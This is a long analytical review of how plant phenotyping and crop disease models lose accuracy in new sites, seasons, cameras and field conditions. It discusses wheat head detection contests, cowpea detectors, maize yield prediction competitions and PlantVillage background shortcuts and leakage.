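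The heads that the detectors missed were about 35% smaller than the average head, and many were underdeveloped or partly hidden. Human labelers can also disagree about such heads. The 2021 winner found twice as many small heads as the other two detectors, but it also produced more false alarms than the 2020 entry, which had the fewest. When the goal is only to count heads, missed heads lower the total and false alarms raise it.

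### Detecting heads and counting them

False alarms and misses both lower detection accuracy, but they offset each other in a count, so a more accurate detector can give a worse count. Suppose a plot has 100 heads. One detector draws 100 boxes, 80 of them correct. With 20 false alarms and 20 misses, its accuracy is 80/120 = 0.67, but its count is exact. Another detector draws 76 boxes, all correct. Its accuracy is 0.76, but its count is 24% too low.

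Accuracy limits how wrong a count can be. If the accuracy is *a* and every error is a miss, the count is too low by a fraction 1 − *a* of the true number. If every error is a false alarm, it is too high by a fraction 1/*a* − 1. At an accuracy of 0.8, the count can be at most 20% too low or 25% too high. At 0.5, it can be anywhere from half to double the true number. David and colleagues found that the 2021 winner counted poorly where its accuracy was very low, but above 0.5 they saw no clear relationship between its accuracy and how well it counted.

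David's doctoral thesis, *The challenge of robust trait estimates with Deep Learning* (2021), reports each detector's relative counting error (the root mean square error divided by the average count) for each session. The last row below is the median over all 18 test sessions.

| Test session | Baseline | 2020 entry | 2021 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSU_1, Kansas | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| UQ_8, Australia | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
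| UQ_7, Australia | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| NAU_3, China | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Terraref_2, Arizona | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Median | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The 2020 entry had a higher detection accuracy than the baseline in every session, and yet it counted worse in 13 of the 18. It had removed many of the baseline's false alarms while missing about as many heads, so less was left to offset the misses. The Chinese sessions show the same effect in the 2021 winner, whose accuracy there was excellent and whose counting error was above 0.2. (The 2023 paper says "below 0.2" at this point, which looks like a slip, since the thesis gives 0.202 and 0.237.)

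Earlier studies had reported counting errors of 0.06 and 0.11, but they trained and tested within individual wheat fields. The 2021 winner did about as well in several of the new sessions and much worse in others. For users who need only the number of heads, David and colleagues suggest models that estimate the count directly, without drawing boxes. Such models had counted better on the 2020 dataset, but it was not yet known whether they would also do so in new places.

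### Compared with people in the field

Human counts are not exact either. For 185 Australian plots, researchers counted the wheat heads inside a frame in the field, photographed the frame, and later boxed the heads in the photographs. The 2021 winner's counts had a relative error of 0.205 against the field counts, about the same as the difference between the two human counts.

People counting wheat heads in photographs found about 33 more per square metre than people counting in the field. The organizers had expected fewer, since leaves hide some heads from the camera. Their explanation is that people in the field do not mark the heads they have counted, so they skip some and count others twice, while people working from photographs draw a box around each head they count.

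To judge which count was closest to the truth, they used triple collocation, a method that compares three measurements of the same thing when nobody knows the true value. It assumes that the three make independent errors. Let *r* be the correlation between two sets of counts. The squared correlation of the field counts with the truth is then

*r*(field, photo) × *r*(field, model) / *r*(photo, model).

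With the figures in David's thesis, the formula gives 0.78 for field counts (0.860 × 0.854 / 0.938), 0.94 for people counting on photographs and 0.93 for the model. The comparison favours the photograph counts and the model because both used the same photographs. Both miss any head hidden from the camera, which makes them agree with each other and makes the field count look less accurate. David and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with independent methods.

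A model's counts can also correlate highly with human counts and still be consistently off. The winning model counted about 52 fewer heads per square metre than the people who labelled the same photographs, a shortfall of nearly a fifth of the average density. A breeder can correct for this, or ignore it when comparing cultivars, if the shortfall is similar in every plot. But if it grows in dense plots, the model undercounts the cultivars with the most heads by the largest amount.

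The second comparison, on 163 French plots, gave a relative error of 0.167. Some of that error did not come from the detector, because the field teams counted a different part of the plot from the one photographed, and at some sites they counted almost three weeks earlier. The French crop institute Arvalis and INRAE already use the 2021 winner instead of manual counts when photographs are taken under well-defined conditions. However, David and colleagues conclude from their own session-by-session tests that such models still need significant improvement before they can detect small differences between genotypes.

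### Labelling every pixel

Wang, Zenkl and colleagues extended the collaboration from wheat heads to leaves and stems in *The Global Wheat Full Semantic Organ Segmentation (GWFSS) dataset*. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class, here head, stem, leaf or background. The images come from 11 institutions and 67 field sites and cover growth from emergence to maturity. People labelled 1,096 of them pixel by pixel, and another 52,078 have no labels. Weeds and dead plant residue count as background, so a model cannot identify wheat by green colour alone.

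The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), applies the box-overlap measure to the pixels of each class and averages the results over the four classes. Wang and colleagues first trained two models, Segformer and the older DeepLabV3+, using a random split of all the images. They then trained both models on images from seven institutions, chose the best version of each on images from Tokyo, and tested it on images from the University of Queensland.

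| Class | Segformer, random split | Segformer, Queensland | DeepLabV3+, random split | DeepLabV3+, Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 82.4 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Background | 84.5 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 74.3 |
| Head | 82.9 | 66.1 | 81.5 | 46.3 |
| Stem | 44.9 | 19.2 | 39.4 | 6.6 |
| Mean | 73.7 | 60.6 | 70.9 | 52.2 |

Segformer's mean fell by 13 points and DeepLabV3+'s by almost 19. Both ways of training used about 770 images, so the amount of data does not explain the fall. Without a control like the one in WILDS, we can't tell how much of it is due to harder images, and the Australian images are very varied. Leaf scores hardly changed, but stems, which are thin and often hidden, became almost undetectable for DeepLabV3+. The random split also understated the gap between the two models, which was 2.8 points there and 8.5 in Queensland.

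A competition on this dataset followed in 2025. CVPPA, a workshop on computer vision for plants and agriculture, announced travel awards for performance and for innovation on its *Global Wheat Full Semantic Segmentation (GWFSS)* page. According to Cao, Hu and Lu (2025), in *First Place Solution to the MLCAS 2025 GWFSS Challenge*, competitors received only 99 labelled images and 64,368 unlabelled ones, all from nine groups of images that the organizers call domains. The 99 validation images came from the same nine domains. The 110 test images came from a tenth domain, and competitors had no unlabelled images from it to train on. The rules also barred other data, extra hand labelling and models pretrained on anything larger than a standard collection of everyday photographs.

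The winning team focused on stems, which were the weak point because they made up only about 3% of the labelled pixels. Its starting model scored 0.728 on the validation set, and a component that preserves fine detail added 0.001. The team then used a teacher model to label unlabelled images, picked the 500 images with the most stem from each domain, and trained a student model on these and the real labels. The student's weights replaced the teacher's, and each later step moved the teacher's weights 0.04% of the way toward the student's. This added 0.014. The largest gain, 0.027, required no further training. The team enlarged each image by factors of up to 3.5, segmented it at every size and averaged the results, which raised the score to 0.770.

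Cao and colleagues' model scored 0.747 on the unseen domain, a drop of 2.4 points. They credit the small drop mainly to learning from unlabelled images, but they measured the effect of each step only on familiar domains. Two other teams also trained on predicted labels and combined several models, and their scores fell further. The second-place model, described in *Pseudo-Label Refinement for Robust Wheat Head Segmentation via Two-Stage Hybrid Training* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), fell from 0.748 to 0.710. The model in *Decoder-aware Self-Supervised Continual Pretraining...* (Ghosh, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2025) fell from 0.736 to 0.679.

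The leaderboard lists twelve teams with both a combined score for the nine familiar domains and a score for the tenth, unseen domain. All twelve scored 2 to 6 points lower on the unseen domain, but only one neighbouring pair swapped places in the ranking. The test on familiar domains therefore overstated how well every model would do on the new one, but still identified the better models. The 2020 contest and the Queensland test are reasons not to rely on rankings holding up this way.

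### How many unseen places a test needs

After the 2020 contest, the organizers recommended testing on at least 10 to 15 domains with contrasting conditions. The 2021 contest met that number with 18 test sessions, but 18 is still few when the entries are close. First and second place were 0.5 points apart, so the second-place entry could have closed the gap by gaining 9 points in any one session. David and colleagues acknowledge that luck may have affected the result.

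Five of the 18 sessions also come from stations that supplied validation images, three from Gatton in Australia and two from Baima in China. The Gatton images are five years apart and come from different camera platforms, but a strict test of new places would have kept each station in only one split. The 2025 contest did keep its test domain separate, but one unseen domain is not enough to tell whether a drop of 2 to 6 points is typical.

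David and colleagues suggest rotating the sessions through training, validation and test, so that each in turn serves as the unseen place. This would show how much the drop in performance varies, whereas a contest gives only one figure for it. Rotation is hard to fit into a prize competition because the test set must be secret, and competitors cannot train on secret sessions.

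## Which matters most: a new place, season, cultivar or camera?

In most of the wheat sessions the site, date, cultivars and camera changed together, so we can't tell from the wheat scores which change lowered them. Researchers have separated these factors better in other crops. On cowpea, a detector lost less than 2 points of mAP@50 on genotypes it had not seen, about 11 points in a new year, and between 9 and 25 points at a new site. On maize seedlings, flying a drone about twice as high over the same plots on the same day lowered a detector's accuracy by 34 points, though accuracy is a different measure from mAP@50, so this drop can't be compared with those on cowpea. The cowpea results are good evidence that a new environment is harder than a new genotype from the same breeding population, but much weaker evidence that a new site is harder than a new year.

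### Cowpea at two sites in two seasons

Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, trained detectors to find cowpea flowers and pods. Their photographs come from breeding trials in 2022 and 2023 at Davis and at the Kearney research station in Parlier, both in California's Central Valley. An operator drove the same rover through the plots each time, with the cameras 1.5 m above the ground. The plants were 168 of the 305 lines in a population bred by intercrossing several parents, along with a few of those parents. The researchers left out lines likely to flower too late to mature.

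Plant breeding specialists drew boxes around 6,926 flowers in 992 images and 4,998 pods in 596 images. The images come from two sites in two years, which gives four environments. Kamangir and colleagues used the same detector (YOLOv11x) and settings in every test and changed only the training images. They withheld from training some genotypes, a whole year, a whole site, or a year or site together with some genotypes. The scores below are mAP@50.

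| What was new in the test images | Training images | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four environments | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Genotypes | all four environments | 74.6 ± 2.08 | 64.0 ± 1.40 |
| Year | 2022 | 65.7 ± 4.74 | 51.6 ± 2.05 |
| Year | 2023 | 64.5 ± 9.55 | 50.2 ± 1.41 |
| Site | Davis | 51.7 ± 0.99 | 51.3 ± 1.48 |
| Site | Kearney | 67.3 ± 4.38 | 48.2 ± 0.00 |
| Site and genotypes | Davis | 50.6 ± 3.82 | 53.8 ± 4.81 |
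| Site and genotypes | Kearney | 60.8 ± 0.28 | 45.0 ± 2.76 |
| Year and genotypes | 2022 | 58.6 ± 5.87 | 48.4 ± 1.20 |
| Year and genotypes | 2023 | 63.1 ± 9.03 | 45.9 ± 0.78 |

New genotypes alone lowered the flower score by 1.7 points and the pod score by 1.1, which is within the spread of the scores. Every change of environment lowered the score by at least 9 points. Averaged over the two directions, a new year lowered the flower score by 11.2 points and a new site by 16.8. For pods, the drops were nearly equal, at 14.2 points for a new year and 15.4 for a new site.

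Across the eight rows with a new environment, scores fell by an average of 16.0 points for flowers and 15.8 for pods. Kamangir and colleagues conclude that pods are more sensitive to new conditions, because they vary more in shape, hide behind leaves and look like stems. But pods lost more only as a share of their lower starting score (24% against 21%).

A flower detector trained at Davis lost 24.6 points at Kearney, while one trained at Kearney lost only 9.0 points at Davis. Their errors also differed. At Kearney, the Davis detector found only 58% of the flowers, down from 72% in familiar conditions, but 78% of its boxes were still correct, down from 81%. The Kearney detector found 73% of the flowers at Davis, but only 68% of its boxes were correct.

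It is tempting to conclude that Kearney is the better place to collect training images. The pod results point the other way, since the Davis detector lost 13.8 points at Kearney and the Kearney detector lost 16.9 at Davis. The size of the asymmetry also depends on the score. The formula that the wheat results needed for converting precision and recall gives the following approximate detection accuracies for flowers:

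- 61% in familiar conditions
- 59% with new genotypes
- 54% in a new year, in either direction
- 54% at Davis after training at Kearney
- 50% at Kearney after training at Davis

The 16-point difference between the sites in mAP@50 shrinks to 4 points in detection accuracy. The extra flowers the Kearney detector finds raise its mAP@50, and its low-confidence false alarms lower that score only a little, while detection accuracy counts every false alarm above the cut-off in full. A breeder who runs the detector at one fixed cut-off would notice less difference between a new site and a new year than the mAP@50 scores suggest.

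### Is a new site worse than a new year?

Only the flower score of 51.7 at Kearney clearly separates the effect of site from that of year in the table. The flower score for the opposite direction, 67.3, is higher than both scores for a new year, and the four pod scores are within 3.4 points of one another.

The scores are also noisier than the table suggests, because each cell probably averages just two of them. Two numbers printed to one decimal place can only have standard deviations of 0.00, 0.07, 0.14, 0.21 and so on. The paper gives 48 standard deviations for mAP@50, precision and recall in rows with a new environment, and 46 of them are on that list. The ±9.55 for flowers in 2022 would mean two scores about 13.5 points apart, roughly 71 and 58, which is more than the average drop for a new year. One pod result even improved, from 51.3 to 53.8, when the genotypes were new as well as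 the site.

More runs would reduce the noise, but two sites would still be too few to represent sites in general. Another pair of stations might differ much less than Davis and Kearney, and a season of drought or disease might change the plants much more than the shift from 2022 to 2023 did. These four environments can show that environment matters, but not how the typical difference between sites compares with the typical difference between years.

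The amount of training data also complicates the comparison. When Kamangir and colleagues withheld some genotypes, they could still train on images from all four environments. When they withheld a site or a year, they lost two of the four environments and probably about half of the images, though the paper doesn't give the number of training images in each experiment. With 992 flower images in total, losing several hundred could easily matter. Part of the gap between the genotype row and the others may therefore come from training on fewer images, and a fair comparison would cut all of the training sets to the same size.

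The Kearney test also did not control for difficulty. In WILDS, about half of the wheat detector's drop in performance remained when it trained on images from the new fields, because those fields were harder. Kearney's flowers could likewise be harder for any model to detect, including one trained on them. Labelled images from Kearney exist, so the researchers could check this by training on a matched set that includes some of them.

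A familiar-conditions score is too high if the test images are near-copies of training images, but near-copies seem to have raised the cowpea baseline only slightly. They arise easily when a vehicle photographs a field continuously. *AAMBERS-UAV* (2026) reports an extreme case in drone images of weedy rice, a weed of rice fields. Its supplied split put images from every flight into the training, validation and test sets, and every test image had a training image within two frames of it. The cowpea rover took ten pictures a second at 2 metres per second, or one every 20 cm, so neighbouring frames could have ended up on both sides of the baseline split. But the genotype experiment also removed most near-copies, because images of a withheld genotype come from other plots, and the flower score fell by only 1.7 points.

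The same experiment provides weaker evidence about cultivars in general because all of the lines descend from the same parents. A "new" genotype is therefore a relative of those in the training set, and selecting lines that flowered in time made them more alike. Material from another breeding programme might have flowers, leaves and growth habits that none of the 168 lines share. Genotype also seemed to matter more in new environments, where new genotypes lowered the flower score by 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 in familiar environments, although the combined experiments probably had even fewer training images.

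Kamangir and colleagues advise breeders with a small labelling budget to photograph more sites and years rather than more genotypes. This is sensible advice, and the size of the gap between the genotype row and the rest supports it. The direct test would be to label, say, 300 images of many genotypes in one environment and 300 images of fewer genotypes across several environments, and see which detector does better somewhere new. (The researchers' other remedy, computer-rendered images of cowpea, belongs with methods for reducing the drop, and so do their results from adding a few local photographs.)

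### A year is also a date

"Season", like "site", is a loose label. Kamangir and colleagues used only images from June, July and August, around flowering, to keep the growth stages comparable. Their year effect therefore leaves out some of the variation a breeder would see if a flight happened a week later than planned. Koh and colleagues doubted that growth stage explained the drops in Kansas, but their evidence came from four sessions.

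*Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts* (2025) separates the effect of date from that of year a little better. The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN on drone images from 7 August and tested it on three later dates. It did about as well on 14 August 2018 and 12 August 2019 as on the original test images, and sometimes better. On 20 August 2019 its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell to 0.480, which corresponds to a detection accuracy of about 32%.

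A change of year can't explain that result, because the detector had worked well eight days earlier in the same year. The state of the plants, the light or the flight may have changed between the two dates. With only one flight date per year, the team would have concluded that the detector did or didn't work in a different year, depending on which of the two August days they flew.

### The four questions breeders ask

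Plant breeders use a formal version of the cowpea design to test yield predictions. In genomic prediction, they fit a statistical model relating DNA markers to yield in plants they have already tested, then use it to predict the yield of plants with known DNA but no trial results. They check the model by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the part they set aside. The table below lists the labels they often use for four ways of choosing that part.

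| Scheme | Genotype | Environment | What the breeder wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV2 | tested elsewhere | tested with other genotypes | How would this line have done at a station that didn't grow it? |
| CV1 | new | tested | How would a new cross have done in trials we have already run? |
| CV0 | tested | new | How will a known cultivar do next season or at a new station? |
| CV00 | new | new | How will a new cross do next season or at a new station? |

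The cowpea experiments with new genotypes correspond to CV1, experiments with a new site or year to CV0, and experiments with both to CV00. The baseline resembles CV2, except that CV2 requires the tested combination of genotype and environment to be missing from the training data.

In both CV0 and CV00, a "new environment" may mean a familiar station in a new season or a station with no history. A familiar station has known soil and past yields from which to estimate its typical level, but at a station with no history, a model has to work from measured conditions. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on historical rice trials from Bangladesh. It regresses performance on environmental covariates (measurements that describe each location's conditions)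 and cross-validates the predictions. It also derives the variance of individual predictions and of pairwise comparisons, so a breeder can judge how uncertain the predicted difference between two rice cultivars is.

A yield model has to forecast how plants will grow, which is hard for a new hybrid because nobody has seen it grow. A detector works from a photograph of the actual plant, so a new genotype is a problem only if it looks unusual. The small genotype effect in the cowpea study therefore doesn't imply that yield is easy to predict for new genotypes in a breeding programme.

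### Predicting next year's maize

Genomes to Fields is a public collaboration that has grown maize hybrids at sites across the United States since 2014. It ran an open competition on its data from November 2022 to January 2023. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes and analyses the competition. Competitors received yields for 4,683 hybrids in 217 environments from 2014 to 2021, along with DNA markers and records of weather, soil and management. They had to predict the yields of 548 hybrids in 26 environments in 2022, a season for which they received weather, soil and management records but no yields. Of 128 registered teams, 30 submitted a model, and each could check its score up to five times.

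Only 8% of the 2022 hybrids had been in earlier trials, so the test was mostly CV00. In the records used for *MixINN* (2026), a later yield model, 94% of the test yields come from new hybrids and 6% from known hybrids, all in new environments. But the stations were already known, so the competition tested whether a model could predict a new season and did not measure accuracy in a new place.

The organizers calculated the root mean square error in each of the 26 environments and averaged the results. The winning team, from the seed company Corteva, had an error of 2.329 tonnes per hectare, about 23% of the average yield of roughly 10 tonnes. The top ten teams had errors within 0.215 tonnes per hectare of one another, and their methods ranged from classical breeding statistics to neural networks.

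An error in tonnes combines error in a site's average yield with error in the differences between hybrids, which a breeder would want to keep apart. Suppose three hybrids yield 9, 10 and 11 tonnes at a site. A model that predicts 7, 8 and 9 ranks them perfectly, but its root-mean-square error is 2.0 tonnes because it underestimates the site's average yield. A model that predicts 10 for all three has an error of only 0.82 tonnes but can't rank them. A farmer planning grain storage would prefer the second model, and a breeder would prefer the first.

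Washburn and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations between predicted and observed yields. For the correlation within environments, they compared hybrids at the same site, then averaged the results over the sites. The correlation across environments pools all the records, so it is high if a model predicts which sites yield well.

| Team | Rank by error | Error (t/ha) | Correlation within environments | Correlation across environments |
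|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAC (Corteva) | 1 | 2.329 | 0.357 | 0.631 |
| igorkf | 2 | 2.345 | undefined | 0.600 |
| Purdue | 6 | 2.402 | 0.161 | 0.631 |
| AllModelsAreWrong | 15 | 2.646 | 0.272 | 0.575 |
| DeepCropVision | 18 | 2.739 | −0.131 | 0.388 |

Even the winner's predictions explained only about 13% of the variation among hybrids at the same site (0.357 squared), compared with 40% in the pooled records. Purdue matched the winner's pooled correlation, but its within-site correlation was less than half the winner's. DeepCropVision's predictions partly distinguished good environments from poor ones, but their average correlation with yield within sites was slightly negative. Observed yields contain experimental error, so no model could reach a correlation of 1, but the gap between the pooled and within-site correlations is too large and consistent to come from that error alone.

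The second-placed team used no genetic data and finished 0.016 tonnes behind the winner. Its correlation within environments is undefined, as happens when a model predicts the same yield for every hybrid at a site. Washburn and colleagues note that some genetic information may have entered the model indirectly, because the project grows hybrids where they are adapted and the environmental data came from a method that made limited use of genetics. But they doubt that such predictions would help a breeder much.

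Predicting a site's overall yield was also hard. The highest-yielding environment of 2022, in Wisconsin, yielded more than nearly every team predicted, while sites in Iowa and Nebraska yielded less than predicted. The teams predicted similar yields for most Midwestern sites, and their predictions had a narrower range than the actual yields. The largest errors were at the best and worst sites, where a model trained to minimize average error tends to predict yields too close to the average.

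The winners combined two models. One estimated each environment's average yield from its location, weather and management, and weighted genetic information from earlier environments by its relevance to the new one. The other gave each hybrid a single genetic value for all sites. Averaging in the simpler model raised the correlation within environments from 0.263 to 0.357. The team later concluded that most of its ability to rank hybrids came from the simpler model, not from the one that used genotype-by-environment interaction to try to predict which hybrids suited which sites.

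Washburn and colleagues recommended scoring future contests by correlation if the aim was to help breeders. The organizers of the next contest, described in *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026), switched to the average correlation across test locations. A model that predicted only site averages would have earned no credit under this rule. Competitors could train on data from 272 environments and had to predict 1,063 hybrids at 23 locations.

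Kamangir and colleagues measured how well the detector found flowers, but not whether the counts ranked the genotypes correctly. Missed flowers distort a ranking only if the detector misses a larger share of some genotypes' flowers than of others', so a drop of 25 points could be a small or a serious problem for selection.

### The same field from twice the height

The cowpea study kept the camera constant, but a new site nearly always comes with a different camera. Velumani, Lopez-Lozano and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of Maize Plant Density from UAV RGB Images*, isolated one part of that change, image resolution. At each of two French sites, they flew drones over the same young maize plants twice in one day with the same camera, at 16 to 20 metres and then at 30 to 40 metres. One pixel covered about 0.65 cm of ground on the higher flight, compared with 0.3 cm on the lower one.

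A Faster R-CNN was trained on 19,841 plants photographed from low flights at six other French sites, then tested on 36 small plots with 3,256 plants. The table gives its detection accuracy and its relative counting error, the same measure used for the wheat detectors. A box needed an overlap of only 0.25 to count as correct.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
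| low flights | low flights | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| low flights | high flights | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| low flights | high flights, enlarged | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| low flights | high flights, sharpened by a neural network | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| low flights, artificially coarsened | high flights | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| low flights, artificially coarsened | low flights, artificially coarsened | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| low flights, artificially coarsened | low flights | 0.56 | 0.52 |

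(The paper prints a counting error of 0.58 in a second table for the case in the second row, and gives 0.49 in the text for the enlarged images.)

The test sites were new to the detector in every row, but it reached 0.88 when the resolution matched. Velumani and colleagues cite an earlier result by David's team of about 0.8 for maize at unseen sites with similar images. Detecting these plants is easier than finding wheat heads because the plots had no weeds and the plants had only three to five leaves, so they hardly overlapped. For such plants, doubling the flight height hurt detection far more than moving to a new site.

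Part of the reason is that the plants looked smaller in the images. The average plant shrank from 1,336 pixels to 437 at one site and from 891 to 156 at the other, while the training plants averaged between 806 and 2,253 pixels, depending on the site. The detector searched for objects of the size it was trained on and missed the rest. Enlarging the high-flight images recovered 9 of the 34 lost points.

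A detector can also fail on images sharper than those it trained on. One trained on coarsened images scored only 0.56 on sharp ones because it tended to draw two boxes inside a single large plant. A better camera or lower flights would not have helped without retraining the model.

Resolution in centimetres per pixel does not fully describe how images change with flight height. When Velumani and colleagues trained and tested a detector on low-flight images coarsened to the resolution of the high flights, it scored 0.89. The same detector scored 0.76 on real high-flight images, which had lost texture and colour that the coarsened ones kept. The researchers suspect that the camera, its settings and the JPEG compression caused the loss. Training on a mixture of sharp and artificially coarsened images raised accuracy to 0.91 on low flights but left it at 0.64 on real high flights. The experiment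 covers one crop and two sites, but it is the best controlled of these comparisons because nearly everything except the flight height stayed the same.

### A different camera or a faulty one

Tests that change the camera usually change something else too. *An embedded system for the automated generation of labeled plant images* trained a classifier on images from an automated camera rig. The classifier identified 98.4% of new plants of the same species photographed by the rig, and 98.7% when the rig varied its angles and distances at random. On smartphone photographs of the same species against a neutral background, accuracy fell to 89.3% (50 of 56 correct). The standard error is 4.1 points, so the true drop could be as small as 1 point or as large as 17. The background and surroundings changed along with the camera.

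Swapping the training and test cameras can change the result, as swapping Davis and Kearney did. *Automatic detection of alien plant species in action camera images* compares classifiers for *Solidago altissima*, an invasive goldenrod, trained on images from different cameras. The classifier trained on DJI images also recognized the plant in images from the other cameras, but those trained on GoPro or mirrorless images failed on the DJI ones.

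*Potentials and limitations in the application of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of mosquito species identified by their wings, removed most of the camera effect by preprocessing the images. Without preprocessing, accuracy fell by 75.2 points when a classifier trained on microscope images was tested on macro-lens images, and by 62.4 points in the opposite direction. After full preprocessing, which included removing the background and aligning every wing horizontally, the drops were 7.8 and 2.1 points. A mounted wing is much easier to cut out and align than a wheat head in a dense crop, so preprocessing would probably recover less accuracy on field images.

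Some sensor changes hardly matter. *AAMBERS-UAV* trained a segmentation model on colour images combined with multispectral bands, which record light at selected wavelengths, including near-infrared. It then altered only the test images and scored the model by intersection over union, out of 100.

| Change to the multispectral images | Points lost |
|---|---|
| All bands 20% brighter or darker | at most 0.14 |
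| Near-infrared or red-edge band missing | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Shifted by 4 pixels against the colour image | 3.3 |
| Shifted by 8 pixels | 14.1 |
| All bands missing | 14.5 |

An eight-pixel misalignment hurt performance as much as losing the multispectral camera, while a uniform change in brightness had almost no effect. These were artificial faults tested on one trained model, and real light doesn't brighten every part of a field equally. Still, the results suggest that a team moving a multispectral drone to a new site should check camera alignment before worrying about exposure.

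How much a camera change matters also depends on what people need from the images. In *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025), a weed detector had precision and recall of 0.99 to 1.00 on a map stitched together from overlapping drone photographs. On live video from real flights, with lower image quality and changing light, precision fell to about 0.71 and recall to about 0.55. The share of weeds found over a whole flight fell less, from 0.75 to 0.73 in one test condition and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the other, because the drone passed over many weeds several times and needed to detect each one only once.

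## Why do plant disease models trained on laboratory photos fail in the field?

In 2016, a network trained on staged leaf photographs correctly identified the crop and its disease in 99.35% of test photos from the same collection, but in only about 31% of photos from other sources. Networks from 2026 still lose 70 percentage points or more on this kind of test. Such a network can partly recognize a disease by traces of how someone photographed it, such as the colour of the backdrop, and test photos from the same collection share those traces. The backdrop cannot be the whole explanation, however, because cutting out the background has recovered only a few percentage points.

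### PlantVillage and the 99% result

The laboratory photos come from PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 images of single leaves from 14 crops. Each image has one of 38 labels, which pair a crop with one of 26 diseases or with "healthy". The collectors picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black sheet and photographed them outdoors with a single digital camera (Noyan, 2022, *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*), so "laboratory" here loosely means a controlled setting. According to *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*, they usually took several pictures of each leaf while turning it, and generally chose diseased leaves with easily visible symptoms.

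Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on PlantVillage in 60 set-ups. The best result came from GoogLeNet, pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on 80% of the leaf images. When trained on only 20%, it still reached 98.2%. Mohanty and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had not overfitted, but it could also mean that the photographs are so alike that a fifth of them can represent the rest.

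The researchers then gathered 121 photos from Bing Image Search and 119 from an agricultural image library, and accuracy fell to 31.40% and 31.69%, respectively. Random guessing among the 38 classes would score 2.6%. Both accuracy figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the set-up that did best on those photos. Farmers normally know which crop they are growing, and when the choice was limited to classes for the right crop, accuracy rose to 47.8% and 54.5%, compared with 22.5% and 31.4% for guessing.

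Mohanty and colleagues published these results alongside the 99% figure and expected that a larger and more varied set of training photos would be enough to improve them substantially. Few other researchers ran such a check. Only two of the 19 studies in *Convolutional Neural Networks for the Automatic Identification of Plant Diseases*, a 2019 review, tested on an independent dataset.

### How a network learns a shortcut

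A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photos of healthy leaves, 950 of them taken against a black sheet, and 1,000 photos of blighted leaves, 950 of them taken against a grey sheet. Training reduces the network's average error, and the brightness of the sheet is much simpler to learn than the texture of a small lesion. A network that uses only brightness is already right 95% of the time. Only the 100 exceptions still push training towards the lesions, and the network can memorize some of those. A random test set has the same pattern, so the network scores well there too. In a field there is no sheet, and the network has only the little it learned about lesions.

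Noyan tested whether a model could classify PlantVillage photos from pixels that almost never show signs of disease. He kept only eight pixels from each photo, one at each corner and one at the middle of each side. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, named the crop and disease correctly from these pixels 49.0% of the time. In a control test on handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds, the same method scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

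A model can classify 49% of Noyan's test images correctly from eight background pixels. Some of that accuracy may come from matching photos of the same leaf, because Noyan split the images at random and pictures of one leaf on one sheet could end up in both the training and test sets. The pixels may also reveal the crop more than the disease, if the collectors photographed one crop at a time.

Noyan also argues that cutting the leaf out from its background does not remove the problem, because the camera and the light affect the leaf too. He trained a model on a single number, the blur of each image, and it scored 11.7% on whole photos and 10.0% on cut-out leaves. This evidence is weaker than the pixel test because the 2.6% baseline assumes classes of equal size. One tomato virus accounts for at least 3,209 images, so a model that always predicted that virus would score at least 6%.

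The pixel test measures how much label information the background contains, which may be more than a given network uses. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) trained a network on 15 PlantVillage classes. In the final training stage, the images were split equally among whole photos, leaves on black and leaves on random noise. The network scored 98.97% on whole photos, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. Always naming the largest class would score 15.5%, so this network used the background little. Molhi and colleagues suspect that leaf outlines survived in some of the "background" images. They report the background score only for the finished network, so their comparison doesn't show how much the special training helped.

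Networks with ordinary training seem to rely on the background more. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The highlighted regions lay mostly off the leaf, even when the prediction was right. The study's best network scored 99.77% on PlantVillage but 28.57% on 252 photos from PlantDoc, which were taken in natural settings. This drop is consistent with reliance on the background, although a heat map cannot prove that the background caused the errors.

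### When test photos are near-copies of training photos

Random splits cause a related problem called leakage, in which information about the test set gets into training. Suppose a photographer takes five pictures of every leaf and a researcher assigns 80% of all pictures to training at random. The chance that a test picture has at least one picture of the same leaf in the training set is

1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%.

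Where they could, Mohanty and colleagues kept all pictures of the same leaf in either the training set or the test set. They had records of which pictures showed the same leaf for 41,112 images, about three quarters of the collection. Other studies have not taken this precaution. *GreenAid*, a 2026 disease detection system, used a version of PlantVillage that augmentation had enlarged to about 87,000 images, and split it by image. An altered copy of a training photo could therefore end up in the test set, and *GreenAid* acknowledges that its score may be an upper bound.

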